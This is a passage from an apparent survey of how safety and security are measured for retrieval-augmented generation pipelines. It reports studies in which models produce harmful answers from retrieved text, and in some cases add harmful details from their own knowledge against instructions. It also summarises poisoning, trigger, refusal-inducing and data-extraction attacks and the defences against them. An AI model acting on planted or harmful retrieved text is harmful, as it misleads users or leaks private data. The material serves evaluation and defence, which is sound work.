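The most developed hazard list comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit that builds benchmarks with companies and universities. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe version 1.0, which has 12 hazards in three groups. (A later section covers the benchmark and its grades.)

| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Physical | violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons |
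| Nonphysical | nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate, privacy |
| Contextual | specialized advice (electoral, financial, medical or legal), sexual content |

A response about crimes, weapons or self-harm may describe the subject but may not enable, encourage or endorse the act. The rule on child sexual exploitation also forbids describing the abuse. A response counts as defamatory only if it is verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. Hateful material is acceptable for education if the response treats the victims with respect, so the quoted editorial would pass.

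Under another rule, a response may give common knowledge but may not turn available information into a plan for a crime or self-harm. This rule is important for RAG because pipelines routinely combine passages from several documents, so an answer can break it even if every retrieved chunk is public and harmless by itself.

Two of the hazards fit pipelines less well. Specialized advice passes if it comes with a disclaimer, and Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators not to check whether it is accurate. A wrong drug dose followed by "consult your doctor" would count as safe, and only a correctness metric would catch it. The privacy rule forbids sensitive information such as bank account numbers regardless of who asks, so a personnel pipeline that shows an employee her own account details would fail. Testers can leave out contextual hazards that don't suit an application, but privacy isn't classed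 as contextual.

AILuminate v1.0 covers general-purpose chatbots, and each test consists of one prompt and one response. A developer could send the same prompts to a RAG pipeline, but the result would depend on which documents the retriever found.

### What retrieval did to eleven models

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested whether retrieval from a trustworthy collection makes a model safer, using 11 models and 5,592 harmful questions from nine public datasets. Each question belonged to one of 16 risk categories, and the right response to each was to decline.

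The collection was English Wikipedia, split into about 20 million passages of at least 1,000 characters. For each question, BM25 retrieved the top five passages, and the model was instructed to use only those. In a second setting, the model could also use its own knowledge, which made almost no difference. Llama Guard 2 judged every response.

An and colleagues also checked the five retrieved passages and found that at least one contained a harmful answer to the question in 5.3 percent of cases. The table separates those cases from the rest. The last column averages the two rates, weighted by each group's share of cases.

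| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Harmful documents | Overall with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 8.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |
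| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% | 22.0% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% | 38.8% |

Eight of the 11 models became much less safe with documents in the prompt. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe responses rose from 0.3 to 9.2 percent, and those responses spread from seven risk categories to all 16. Harmful documents made the results worse for every model, but they were rare, so most unsafe responses followed safe documents (82 percent for Llama-3-8B).

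An and colleagues read a sample of these cases and found two patterns. Sometimes the model used harmless material for a harmful purpose, such as drawing on an article about countering climate-change denial to write a speech promoting denial. In other cases it added harmful details from its training, despite being told to use only the documents. They suspect that the model is less likely to refuse a request to summarize sources because it differs from the requests in safety training. Even one retrieved passage could change a model's behaviour, and more passages tended to make it worse.

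The low rate for Gemma-7B, the apparent exception, is misleading. On 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved passages, it declined to answer 22 percent, while no other model declined more than 5 percent. A model that often fails to find answers in the passages will also fail to find harmful ones. The refusal rate on harmful questions should therefore be reported alongside the rate on harmless ones, as with abstention.

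The exact size of the increase is uncertain. Llama Guard 2 agreed with a second judge on 85 percent of responses, and its false alarms probably fall mostly on answers, since refusals are easy to label as safe. Retrieval led to more answers, which created more chances for false alarms. Some harmful passages may also have been labeled safe, because a passage counted as harmful only if two models flagged it. The harm categories are broad enough to include tailored financial advice and the unauthorized practice of law, and An and colleagues concede that answering legal questions from a collection of statutes might not be a violation. But judge errors would have to be very lopsided to explain a thirtyfold increase.

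### A safer score from a worse generator

All 11 models received the same passages. When two products have different retrievers, their overall rates can be misleading. If a pipeline retrieves harmful material for a share $h$ of the questions, its unsafe-response rate is

$$U = h \, u_h + (1 - h) \, u_s$$

where $u_h$ is the rate of unsafe responses when harmful material is in the context and $u_s$ is the rate when it isn't. In a worked example:

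| | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieves harmful material | 10% of questions | 80% of questions |
| Unsafe responses when it does | 60% | 20% |
| Unsafe responses to the rest | 5% | 5% |
| Overall unsafe-response rate | 10.5% | 17% |

A's overall rate is $0.1 \times 60 + 0.9 \times 5 = 10.5$ percent, and B's is $0.8 \times 20 + 0.2 \times 5 = 17$ percent. A user would therefore get fewer unsafe responses from A on these questions and this collection. But A's generator is three times as likely to respond unsafely when it receives harmful material. Combining A's retriever with B's generator would give a rate of 6.5 percent, while combining B's retriever with A's generator would give 49 percent.

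So A's score depends on its retriever continuing to miss harmful documents. A customer who loads a riskier collection, or an engineer who improves the retriever, could make A far more dangerous without changing the generator. Testers can reveal this dependence by publishing all three rates in the formula.

### Holding the documents fixed

Another way to remove the retriever's influence is to choose the documents in its place, as oracle tests of accuracy do. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) did this for safety. It adapted the AILuminate list into 20 kinds of harm, leaving out privacy, intellectual property, specialized advice and requests to write harmful content. A Claude model read Wikipedia articles and wrote harmful questions that the articles could help answer.

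The full benchmark has 987 questions, but 304 of them concern explosives. The published results therefore use a balanced set of 346, with at most 20 questions for each kind of harm. Every question appears in four conditions:

- no documents
- an oracle context, which is one article containing at least part of the harmful answer
- on-topic documents, usually three, that share the subject but don't contain the answer
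- random documents on harmless subjects such as gardening

Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In the last three conditions, they prompted the model to use only the documents. They first measured accuracy, or how often the response contained the specific harmful information in the reference answer. A high score is good on harmless questions but bad on harmful ones. The first column of results uses 1,000 harmless questions from MIRAGE, Park and colleagues' test set.

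| Model | Harmless, oracle | Harmful, no documents | Harmful, oracle | Harmful, on-topic | Harmful, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90.1% | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.8% | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 84.4% | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 91.9% | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

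Accuracy on harmful questions rose from 6.4–26.0 percent without documents to 41.0–90.7 percent with the oracle context. Poor reading explained Gemma-7B's low score on harmful questions in the earlier study, but it does not explain any low scores here, because every model answered at least 82 percent of the harmless questions from an oracle context. Qwen and Ministral answered harmful questions about as readily as harmless ones.

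Accuracy doesn't measure harm, so three guard models (Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) also judged every response. A response counted as unsafe if at least two of them flagged it. Across all models and conditions, 17 percent of responses were unsafe, while 24 percent were accurate. Some of the difference came from answers that the guard models should probably have flagged, and some from answers with a disclaimer that the information was for educational purposes only.

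For all five models, the unsafe-response rate was highest with the oracle context and lowest with random documents. With on-topic documents, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as safe as without documents, or safer, and Phi's rate was slightly above the very low rate it had without documents. Only Qwen remained clearly less safe. It was the third safest of the five without documents but the least safe with oracle or on-topic ones, so a safety test of the bare model would have misled a builder.

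An example from Qwen suggests how this happens. Without documents, the model refused to answer. With on-topic documents, it noted that they lacked the requested details but then supplied a list of steps from its own knowledge. With random documents, it said the information was missing and stopped. This matches the second pattern An and colleagues found, in which related text leads a model to use harmful knowledge it would otherwise withhold.

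The two studies disagree about how common the problem is. Safe documents raised the unsafe-response rate in nine of An and colleagues' 11 models, but clearly in only one of the five in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. The newer models may have better safety training. The difference may also come from the questions, since the older set includes requests to write things, such as speeches, that a model can fulfil without finding any particular fact, and *RAG-Safety-Bench* excludes these. When a request is for a specific fact, the model has a natural reason to stop if the documents lack it. Running the newer models on the older questions would help show which explanation is right.

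Indira Saravanan and Fraser also conclude that a long context alone doesn't make these models unsafe, because random documents produced the safest behaviour. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because in the sample entry they publish, the random documents total about 8,000 characters and the on-topic ones about 34,000. If other entries are similar, the random condition didn't test a long context.

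The researchers tested only small models, because they had limited computing power and the questions would have broken commercial models' terms of service. Each model answered each question only once, in English and from Wikipedia alone. They also report that models with higher accuracy on harmless oracle questions had lower accuracy on harmful ones, with a correlation of −0.70. This is weak evidence that better models are also safer, because it rests on five models, and five unrelated pairs of numbers would produce a correlation at least that strong about 20% of the time. Without Phi, the correlation weakens to −0.50.

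### Two kinds of refusal

Unlike a safety refusal, an abstention doesn't show that a model is avoiding harmful output, so Indira Saravanan and Fraser had a Claude model separate the two. Abstentions generally became more common when on-topic documents were added, and even more common with random ones.

When asked one question without documents, Phi refused because the request was harmful and suggested where to find support. When given random documents about gardening, it replied only that they didn't cover the subject. A refusal rate counts both responses as successes, but the second doesn't show what Phi would do if someone added a relevant article to the collection. Testing with an oracle context, which contains the relevant information, avoids most of this ambiguity because a refusal is more likely to be due to the request's harmfulness than to missing information.

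Refusal rates also undercount safe behaviour, because many responses were neither refusals nor harmful. When asked how to intercept other people's network traffic, for example, Phi produced a warning that this was illegal and an explanation of how to protect a network instead. A tester who counted only refusals as safe would mark this response as a failure.

Refusals are hard to sort. The Claude model's labels matched those of human annotators on about 85 percent of a sample of 100 responses (kappa of 0.71 to 0.73). In nearly all the disagreements, the annotators thought the response wasn't a refusal, often because it contained an apology for lacking information followed by an answer.

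### Judges disagree, and some hazards suffer more

The three guard models flagged similar shares of all responses (14 percent for Llama Guard, 17 for ShieldGemma and 20 for WildGuard), but they often flagged different ones. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard, and only 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that included ShieldGemma. It also varied with the kind of harm.

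| Kind of harm | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% | 13.0% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% | 15.8% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% | 19.8% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% | 21.5% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% | 21.2% |

ShieldGemma almost never flagged fraud. It checks only for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, so scams probably fall outside its policies. For fraud, a majority vote therefore in effect required both of the other judges to flag the response. A bank that relied on ShieldGemma alone would find almost no unsafe responses involving fraud, the category it cares about most.

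The broad comparisons held up better than the individual labels. The differences between models and conditions were generally similar whichever judge Indira Saravanan and Fraser used. An unsafe-response rate is therefore more trustworthy for comparing conditions under one judge than as an absolute figure, and two vendors' rates from different judges can't be compared directly. (Correcting a rate for a judge's known errors is a subject for a later section.)

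### When the guard model reads the documents too

Guard models serve as judges in tests and as filters in working pipelines. She et al. measured how much retrieved text affects them using the *flip rate*, the share of cases in which adding documents changes a guard's verdict. This metric doesn't require correct labels because it only compares each guard's verdicts with and without the documents.

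The tests covered Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two sizes of OpenAI's open model GPT-oss, which were prompted to act as guards. Adding five Wikipedia passages changed 8.4 percent of verdicts on answers. The same passages changed more of the verdicts on questions, with an average of 10.9 percent and a range of 3 to 24 percent on 6,795 harmful questions from seven datasets. On average, 72 percent of these changes were from "unsafe" to "safe", which was an error because all the questions were harmful.

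A guard model that is stable when judging questions may not be stable when judging answers, and vice versa. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict most often on questions, but was the most stable of the three Llama Guards on answers. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable on questions and the least stable on answers, with a flip rate of about 15 percent.

The documents seem to push verdicts on questions toward "safe". On 1,569 harmless questions that guards tend to flag by mistake, the flip rate was about 14 percent, but only a third of those flips made the verdict wrong. She et al. suggest that guards may associate encyclopedic text with safe content. The push is less obvious for answers. Of 200 flips they examined by hand, 46.5 percent went from safe to unsafe and the rest went the other way. Flips in opposite directions can cancel out, so a pipeline's overall unsafe-response rate could stay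 almost the same even if the guard changed its verdict on many answers.

Adding one passage was enough to cause most of the flips, and adding more had little further effect for most guards. When checking answers, four of the five guards flipped slightly less often with random passages than with relevant ones. Contriever, a retriever that compares embeddings, generally led to fewer flips than BM25 but didn't eliminate them.

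Two remedies helped only a little. Letting the larger GPT-oss model reason for longer lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 points on questions and 1.5 on answers. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved text lowered the flip rate for all five on answers and for three on questions. But on questions, it also raised the share of flips that were for the worse in four of the five guards.

Giving the guard only the question and the answer avoids these flips, and An and colleagues tested their models this way with Llama Guard 2. But a guard without the documents can't check whether an offensive passage is a genuine quotation from the archive. Whichever option a tester chooses, they should report what the guard received, along with its version, prompt and list of hazards.

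## How is security measured, and why can attack success rates not be ranked?

The unsafe answers in An and colleagues' study followed Wikipedia passages that nobody had tampered with. A security test adds an adversary, who might plant a false document, stop the pipeline from answering or get it to reveal a private file. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, group attacks by the property they break:

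- *Integrity*: the pipeline gives a wrong answer, often one that the attacker chose.
- *Availability*: the pipeline refuses or fails to answer legitimate questions.
- *Confidentiality*: the pipeline reveals documents that it may use but must not disclose.

For the first two, testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. For confidentiality, they use several metrics with different units.

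### Thirty percent or 75 percent

In an invented test, an attacker plants a text for each of 100 questions. The retriever returns the planted text 40 times, and the pipeline gives the attacker's answer 30 times. The attack success rate is 30 percent end to end, but 75 percent once the retriever has returned the text:

$$\frac{30}{100} = \frac{40}{100} \times \frac{30}{40}$$

Users of the finished product need the first figure. The second, like the unsafe-response rate when harmful material is in the context, describes only the generator.

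Testers can also use other denominators. Suppose the 100 attempts were five tries at each of 20 questions, and the 30 successes came from 12 of those questions. A tester who counts questions instead of attempts gets 60 percent. A tester could also leave out questions that the pipeline got wrong before the attack, because there was no right answer to corrupt.

The tester also needs to know how often the same output appears without an attack. If the pipeline gives the attacker's answer to 10 of the 100 questions anyway, the attack raised the rate by 20 points, not 30. This correction matters most when few answers are possible, as with yes-or-no questions, where every ordinary mistake matches the attacker's answer. In availability tests, the attacker often wants the pipeline to reply "I don't know", which a good pipeline already does when its documents lack the answer.

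### One attack, many success rates

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 attacks and seven defences under one set of rules, called RAG Security Bench. Seven of the attacks aim to make the pipeline give an answer the attacker has chosen, three aim to make it refuse particular questions, and three aim to make it refuse any question that contains a trigger phrase. The default pipeline searches millions of texts and passes the five best matches to GPT-4o-mini. The same model judges whether each response matches the correct answer or the attacker's.

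Zhang and colleagues set the no-attack rate to zero by choosing the questions. They ran 500 questions through the untouched pipeline, dropped those that already produced the attacker's answer, and drew 100 from the rest. This removes the need for a correction, but different types of attack are then tested on different questions. For attacks that try to make the pipeline answer "I don't know", the filter drops the questions it already declines to answer, which tend to be the hard ones. On Natural Questions, a public set of real Google searches, the pipeline's accuracy before any attack was 99 percent on the questions for those attacks and 82 percent on the questions for attacks that push an answer the attacker chose. The benchmark's rates are therefore comparable within a type of attack but not between types.

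Most attacks did well on the original collections. Zhang and colleagues then added either 5 or 30 texts supporting the correct answer to each targeted question. The table shows attack success rates on Natural Questions.

| Attack | Goal | Original | 5 texts added | 30 texts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | chosen answer | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | chosen answer | 88% | 50% | 20% |
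| JamOracle | refusal | 87% | 5% | 4% |

The five-text version adds only 500 texts to a collection of 2.7 million, but it cuts the success rate of PoisonedRAG, a 2024 attack, by more than four-fifths. One reason is that the original test leaves the generator very little correct text. The pipeline retrieves five texts per question, and several attacks earned a perfect retrieval score on another question set, which is possible only if there are five planted texts per question. PoisonedRAG's retrieval score of 0.96 on Natural Questions therefore means that nearly everything the generator read was planted.

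Zhang and colleagues conclude that a richer collection is a simple and effective layer of defence. Their experiment probably overstates the benefit, because they began each added text with the exact wording of the attacked question. A real defender doesn't know which questions an attacker will pick, and real documents seldom begin with a user's question.

The results also show that a system can retrieve a planted text without acting on it. With five texts added, PoisonedRAG's texts still made up about 48 percent of the retrieved texts, and CorruptRAG-AK's made up about 40 percent. Yet PoisonedRAG succeeded on 11 percent of questions, while CorruptRAG-AK succeeded on 50 percent.

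An attack's success rate can depend as much on how the retriever compares embeddings as on the attack itself. Retrievers use either the angle between embeddings (cosine similarity) or their dot product, which also depends on their length. Phantom, a trigger attack, succeeded on 0 percent of questions with cosine similarity and 97 percent with the dot product. For BadRAG, another trigger attack, the rates were 35 and 81 percent. If a vendor published either figure without the similarity measure, readers could not interpret it.

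The choice of language model also affects the success rate. PoisonedRAG's original evaluation reported 97 percent on Natural Questions with PaLM 2, which Google has since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. Zhang and colleagues varied the model that prepares the planted text and the model that answers, and got rates between 62 and 85 percent. They also tested ten generators from 2025 or earlier and found all of them vulnerable, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted clearly better than the rest.

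An attack's success rate can also differ from the damage the attack does. PoisonedRAG lowered accuracy from 82 to 27 percent, a loss of 55 points, but its success rate was 62 percent, so some of its successes must have been on questions that the pipeline would have got wrong anyway. Another 11 percent of the answers were neither correct nor what the attacker wanted. These count as failed attacks even though the user got no correct answer. Publishing both accuracy and the success rate shows these differences.

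### SafeRAG and the stage of the attack

*SafeRAG* (Liang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested the parts of a pipeline by inserting hostile text at three points: the collection, the retrieved texts, and the texts that remain after filtering. Text inserted after the filter always reaches the generator, so that test measures something like the 75 percent in the worked example. Inserting text into the collection measures something closer to the 30 percent. Attacks were most effective after the filter and least effective in the collection.

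The test set has 100 questions in Chinese, based on news articles from August and September 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, wrote the questions and picked eight supporting passages for each, and people checked them. There are four kinds of attack. "Silver noise" repeats one part of the answer to crowd out the rest. "Inter-context conflict" contradicts a genuine passage. A "soft ad" slips a promotion into a news passage, and "white denial of service" uses a false safety warning to make the generator refuse to answer.

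Liang and colleagues score retrieval with

$$\text{RA} = \frac{\text{Recall(genuine)} + (1 - \text{Recall(hostile)})}{2}$$

where each recall is the share of those texts that the retriever returns. The average hides a lot. A retriever that returns every text gets 0.5, and so does one that returns nothing, although the first exposes the generator to the attack and the second makes the pipeline useless. The two recalls are more informative separately.

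SafeRAG scores answers in two ways. In the first, a model reads the answer and marks each statement in a list as correct, incorrect or impossible to judge, and the tester compares these marks with human labels. The second is an attack success rate, which rises with the share of the attacker's keywords that appear in the answer. RAG Security Bench also reports an attack success rate, but bases it on a judge's verdict on the whole answer. If an answer mentions a planted figure only to reject it, the keyword method can count a success where a judge would not. Such cases seem rare in SafeRAG, since the keyword score agreed with human judgement 96 to 100 percent of the time.

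None of the 14 components was safest against every attack. A hybrid retriever with a reranker resisted silver noise best but was more vulnerable to conflicting text. A compressor that shortens the retrieved texts removed most soft ads and false warnings, but also details the generator needed to handle noise and conflict. Smaller generators such as Baichuan 13B did better than GPT-4 and DeepSeek, perhaps because stronger models respond more readily to the hostile text. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking may not hold for current ones.

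SafeRAG's collections are also tiny. By the paper's definitions, the retriever in the conflict task searches two genuine passages and one hostile one, and returns two of the three. That is enough to compare how components handle an attack, but a success rate from this test is weak evidence of how the attack would fare in a collection of millions of passages, where a hostile passage has to outrank far more genuine ones to be retrieved.

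### What a defence costs

A defence can lower the attack success rate by making the pipeline worse for everyone. Testers should therefore compare accuracy on ordinary questions with and without the defence, when there is no attack. The difference is the utility lost to the defence.

RAG Security Bench allows a rough estimate of this effect because Phantom, one of its attacks, almost never got its planted texts into the top five with the default settings. The results under Phantom therefore show roughly how each defence behaves without an attack. In the table, the first two results columns are for PoisonedRAG and the last two are for Phantom, all on Natural Questions.

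| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy, attack absent in effect | "I don't know", attack absent in effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 27% | 99% | 0% |
| Paraphrasing | 62% | 25% | 69% | 30% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 39% | 98% | 0% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 39% | 95% | 0% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 43% | 84% | 14% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 68% | 82% | 0% |

TrustRAG, which groups the retrieved texts and discards suspicious ones, was by far the best at stopping PoisonedRAG, but it lowered accuracy by 17 points when there was no attack. Zhang and colleagues found in its logs that it often discarded all five texts even when all of them were harmless. InstructRAG, which asks the generator to explain how the texts support its answer, had almost no effect on either accuracy or PoisonedRAG's success. It did much better against attacks that try to make the system refuse to answer,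 and cut JamOracle's success rate from 87 percent to zero.

The last column shows why the no-attack rate has to be measured on the defended pipeline. RobustRAG answers from each retrieved text separately and then combines the results. It replied "I don't know" to 14 percent of these questions, and the benchmark counts those replies as successes for Phantom. Since the planted texts weren't in the prompt, the replies probably came from the defence itself. The 30 percent for paraphrasing, which rewords the question before retrieval, is harder to explain. The new wording may have led the pipeline to retrieve the planted text, or it may have disrupted the pipeline by itself.

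Zhang and colleagues report a larger accuracy loss for TrustRAG, more than 20 percent in most settings. However, they compare the defended pipeline under attack with the undefended pipeline when it is not under attack, so their figure combines the accuracy lost to the defence itself with the damage that the attack still does.

Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how common attacks are. If a defence gains $g$ points of accuracy on attacked questions and loses $c$ points on ordinary ones, it raises overall accuracy only when the attacked share of questions is above

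$$a = \frac{c}{g + c}$$

TrustRAG gained 41 points and lost 17, so $a$ is 17/58, or 29 percent. This is only a rough illustration, because the two figures come from different questions. Few deployments face attacks on that scale, but an attacker's answer can do far more harm than an ordinary mistake. If a deployer considers it 100 times as bad, the same results favour TrustRAG once attackers reach about 0.3 percent of questions. Deployers who weigh that harm differently, such as a bank and a recipe website, could reasonably make opposite choices from the same data.

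### Why leaks have no common scale

Three confidentiality metrics are common. *Membership inference* tests whether an attacker can tell if a particular document is in the collection. The usual score is the AUC, which here is the probability that the attacker's method scores a document in the collection higher than one outside it. *Exact-match extraction* is the share of documents or passages that the attacker gets the pipeline to reproduce word for word. *Recall of personal data* is the share of names, phone numbers and similar details that the attacker recovers.

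Suppose two clinics each have a pipeline with 1,000 patient letters, and the same attacker tests both. The figures are invented.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Membership AUC | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Letters reproduced word for word | 12% | 0% |
| Personal details recovered | 5% | 30% |

Clinic A's pipeline copies out letters, but they are mostly standard appointment notices with few personal details. Clinic B's pipeline never reproduces a letter, but its summaries name patients and their illnesses. Clinic A's pipeline looks worse by exact match and better by the other two metrics.

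No formula converts one of these scores into another. They count different units, namely pairs of documents, whole letters and single details. Their chance levels also differ, since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 but an exact-match rate of about zero. The attacks also cause different harms. For a clinic that treats only HIV, membership alone can reveal a diagnosis, even if the pipeline never discloses a word of the letter.

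Because an AUC is an average, it can also look safe when some documents are seriously exposed. If an attacker can identify 10 percent of the documents with certainty and can only guess at the rest, the AUC is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$. That is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing alone, even though 100 of the 1,000 patients have lost their privacy.

Even scores of the same kind are hard to compare. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier extraction studies used different versions of the same dataset, as well as different embedding models, generators and ways of splitting documents. Only some assumed that the attacker could inspect the embedding model.

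Xu and colleagues' benchmark, KE-Bench, runs the attacks and defences under one protocol. Its four collections are medical conversations, emails from the energy company Enron, text from the Harry Potter books, and encyclopedia entries about Pokémon. Testers can store the documents whole, in chunks or as a graph of linked facts, and choose among three embedding models and several generators, including GPT-4o and open models from the Llama and Qwen families.

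Qi and colleagues describe the attacker's aim as

$$\phi(A, D^*) - \lambda\,\phi(A, D \setminus D^*)$$

where $A$ is everything the pipeline has output over a series of queries, $D^*$ is the part of the collection $D$ that the attacker wants, and $\phi$ measures how much of it the output covers. The second term subtracts irrelevant material, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. The measure $\phi$ can compare wording or meaning, and the choice matters for Clinic B, whose summaries would score low on wording and high on meaning.

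The number of queries also limits the result. An attacker who sends $T$ queries to a pipeline that retrieves $k$ chunks for each can recover at most $Tk$ chunks. Twenty queries with five chunks each can expose no more than 100 chunks, which is 1 percent of a collection of 10,000 and half of a collection of 200. A leak of "1 percent" could therefore mean that the attacker recovered every chunk the pipeline retrieved. Readers need the number of queries and the size of the collection to interpret the percentage.

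KE-Bench includes four defences. One rejects suspicious queries before retrieval, and another returns only chunks that are similar enough to the query. The other two instruct the generator not to reveal raw or private text, or to summarize the documents instead of quoting them. The similarity rule has a drawback like TrustRAG's, because a strict threshold also removes chunks that honest users need. One of the benchmark's main findings is that extraction is sensitive to the format of the stored knowledge. A leakage score measured on whole emails may therefore not hold after an engineer splits the same emails into chunks.

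### Four headline figures

Xu and colleagues use results from four well-known works to show the wider problem. PoisonedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG are attacks, RobustRAG is a defence, and BIPIA is a benchmark for instructions that attackers hide in outside content. The works date from 2023 to 2025, so their results don't describe current products.

| Work | What the figure measures | Main conditions | Figure |
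|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (2024) | share of questions that get the attacker's answer | attacker knows each question and plants five passages for it | 97% |
| Topic-FlipRAG (2025) | shift in the stance of answers across a topic | attacker need not know the exact questions | 0.49 and 0.48 for two models |
| RobustRAG (2024) | share of questions with a guaranteed correct answer | tampering stays within a stated limit | 69–71% on multiple-choice questions, 31–38% on open ones |
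| BIPIA (2023) | size of the test, which reports attack success and utility separately | hidden instructions in five kinds of task | 250 attacker goals, 25 models, 86,250 test prompts |

A higher number is worse for the user in the first two rows and better in the third. Topic-FlipRAG's 0.49 measures how far opinions moved, not the share of questions on which the attack worked. It also isn't evidence that Topic-FlipRAG is a weaker attack than PoisonedRAG, because Topic-FlipRAG has the harder task of changing the answers to questions the attacker hasn't seen.

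A reader cannot convert RobustRAG's 69 percent into an attack success rate of 31 percent. The guarantee covers every attack within the limit, including attacks that nobody has tried. The other 31 percent includes questions that the pipeline gets wrong even without an attack, and questions that it might answer correctly under any real attack but cannot be proved to. RAG Security Bench measured a 31 percent success rate for PoisonedRAG against RobustRAG on Natural Questions, but the match is a coincidence. The guarantee requires genuine evidence to outweigh planted evidence, and planted text filled almost the whole prompt in that test.

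Xu and colleagues selected 135 works from May 2020 to April 2026, of which 64 mainly present attacks, 56 defences and 15 evaluations. They separate attacks on targets fixed in advance from attacks that seek an overall effect, either on unknown future questions or on documents whose contents the attacker doesn't yet know. The second kind is addressed in 31 of the 64 works on attacks, but in only two of the 56 on defences and one of the 15 on evaluations.

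That one evaluation is KE-Bench, which concerns leaks. None of the 15 therefore focuses on wrong or blocked answers to questions that nobody knew beforehand, although PoisonArena partly covers this case with reworded versions of known questions. A company has little evidence to help it judge whether an attacker could bias its pipeline on a whole topic.

There is a similar gap around the collection itself. Forty-two of the 64 attacks begin by planting something in it, while only four defences protect it. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found that poisoning was the largest topic in its own survey, with 28.4 percent of the literature. The exact counts deserve some caution, because a different panel of experts might have picked a different mix of papers. A language model screened the papers for Xu and colleagues and left 552 eligible ones, from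 which experts picked 132 before adding three more. Still, selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 31 to two.

### A reporting card for security results

Xu and colleagues propose that every security result come with a short card. The right-hand column shows the card filled in for one result from RAG Security Bench, PoisonedRAG's 5 percent success rate against TrustRAG.

| Item | What the tester states | Example |
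|---|---|---|
| Where the attack acts | the collection, retrieval, the retrieved text or the extraction of private documents, and the matching layer for a defence | planted text in the collection; the defence filters retrieved texts |
| Objective | integrity, availability or confidentiality | integrity |
| Target scope | known targets, or an overall effect on unknown ones | 100 known questions |
| Knowledge and access | what the attacker knows and can touch | knows the questions and can add texts, but has no access to the retriever |
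| Budget | how much the attacker may plant, change or ask | five texts per question |
| System under test | the pipeline's parts and settings | Contriever, five texts retrieved by cosine similarity, GPT-4o-mini, 2.7 million texts |
| Assumptions | what must hold for the result to apply | the attacker can edit a source that feeds the collection |
| Adaptation | whether the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it | no, the attack is older than the defence |
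| Utility | performance on legitimate questions | 82% accuracy with no attack or defence, 68% with both |
| Latency | the delay that the defence adds | not among the benchmark's metrics |
| Uncertainty | how much the result could vary | average of five runs, variance omitted as small |

Filling in the card exposes weaknesses that are not visible in the 5 percent figure. The most important is that an attacker who knew how TrustRAG picks out suspicious texts could try to adapt to avoid its filter, and might succeed much more than 5 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues found that few defences have been tested against such an attacker, with RobustRAG and RAGShield as notable exceptions. They recommend that testers assume an attacker who knows everything about the defence except its secrets, such as keys.

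The uncertainty entry is also weak, because running the same 100 questions five times shows how much the pipeline's answers vary, but not how much the result would change with a different 100 questions. Latency matters because some defences call the language model several times for each question, and a deployer may turn off a defence that makes users wait.

The card would let readers tell whether two results are comparable, which they often can't do now. Side by side, the cards for PoisonedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG would clearly show the difference in target scope. Anyone comparing Phantom's results of 0 and 97 percent would find the similarity measure in the "system under test" field, provided the tester listed the settings in enough detail.

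Of the six things a standard metric has to specify, the card covers the property and most of the conditions. It has no entry for the unit counted, the judge or the aggregation, so a tester could complete every line and still not know whether 30 percent or 75 percent is the right figure for the worked example. It also has no entry for how often the same output occurs without an attack. Attack budgets have no common unit, because five planted texts per question, 20 queries and control of 1 percent of a collection can't be converted into one another.

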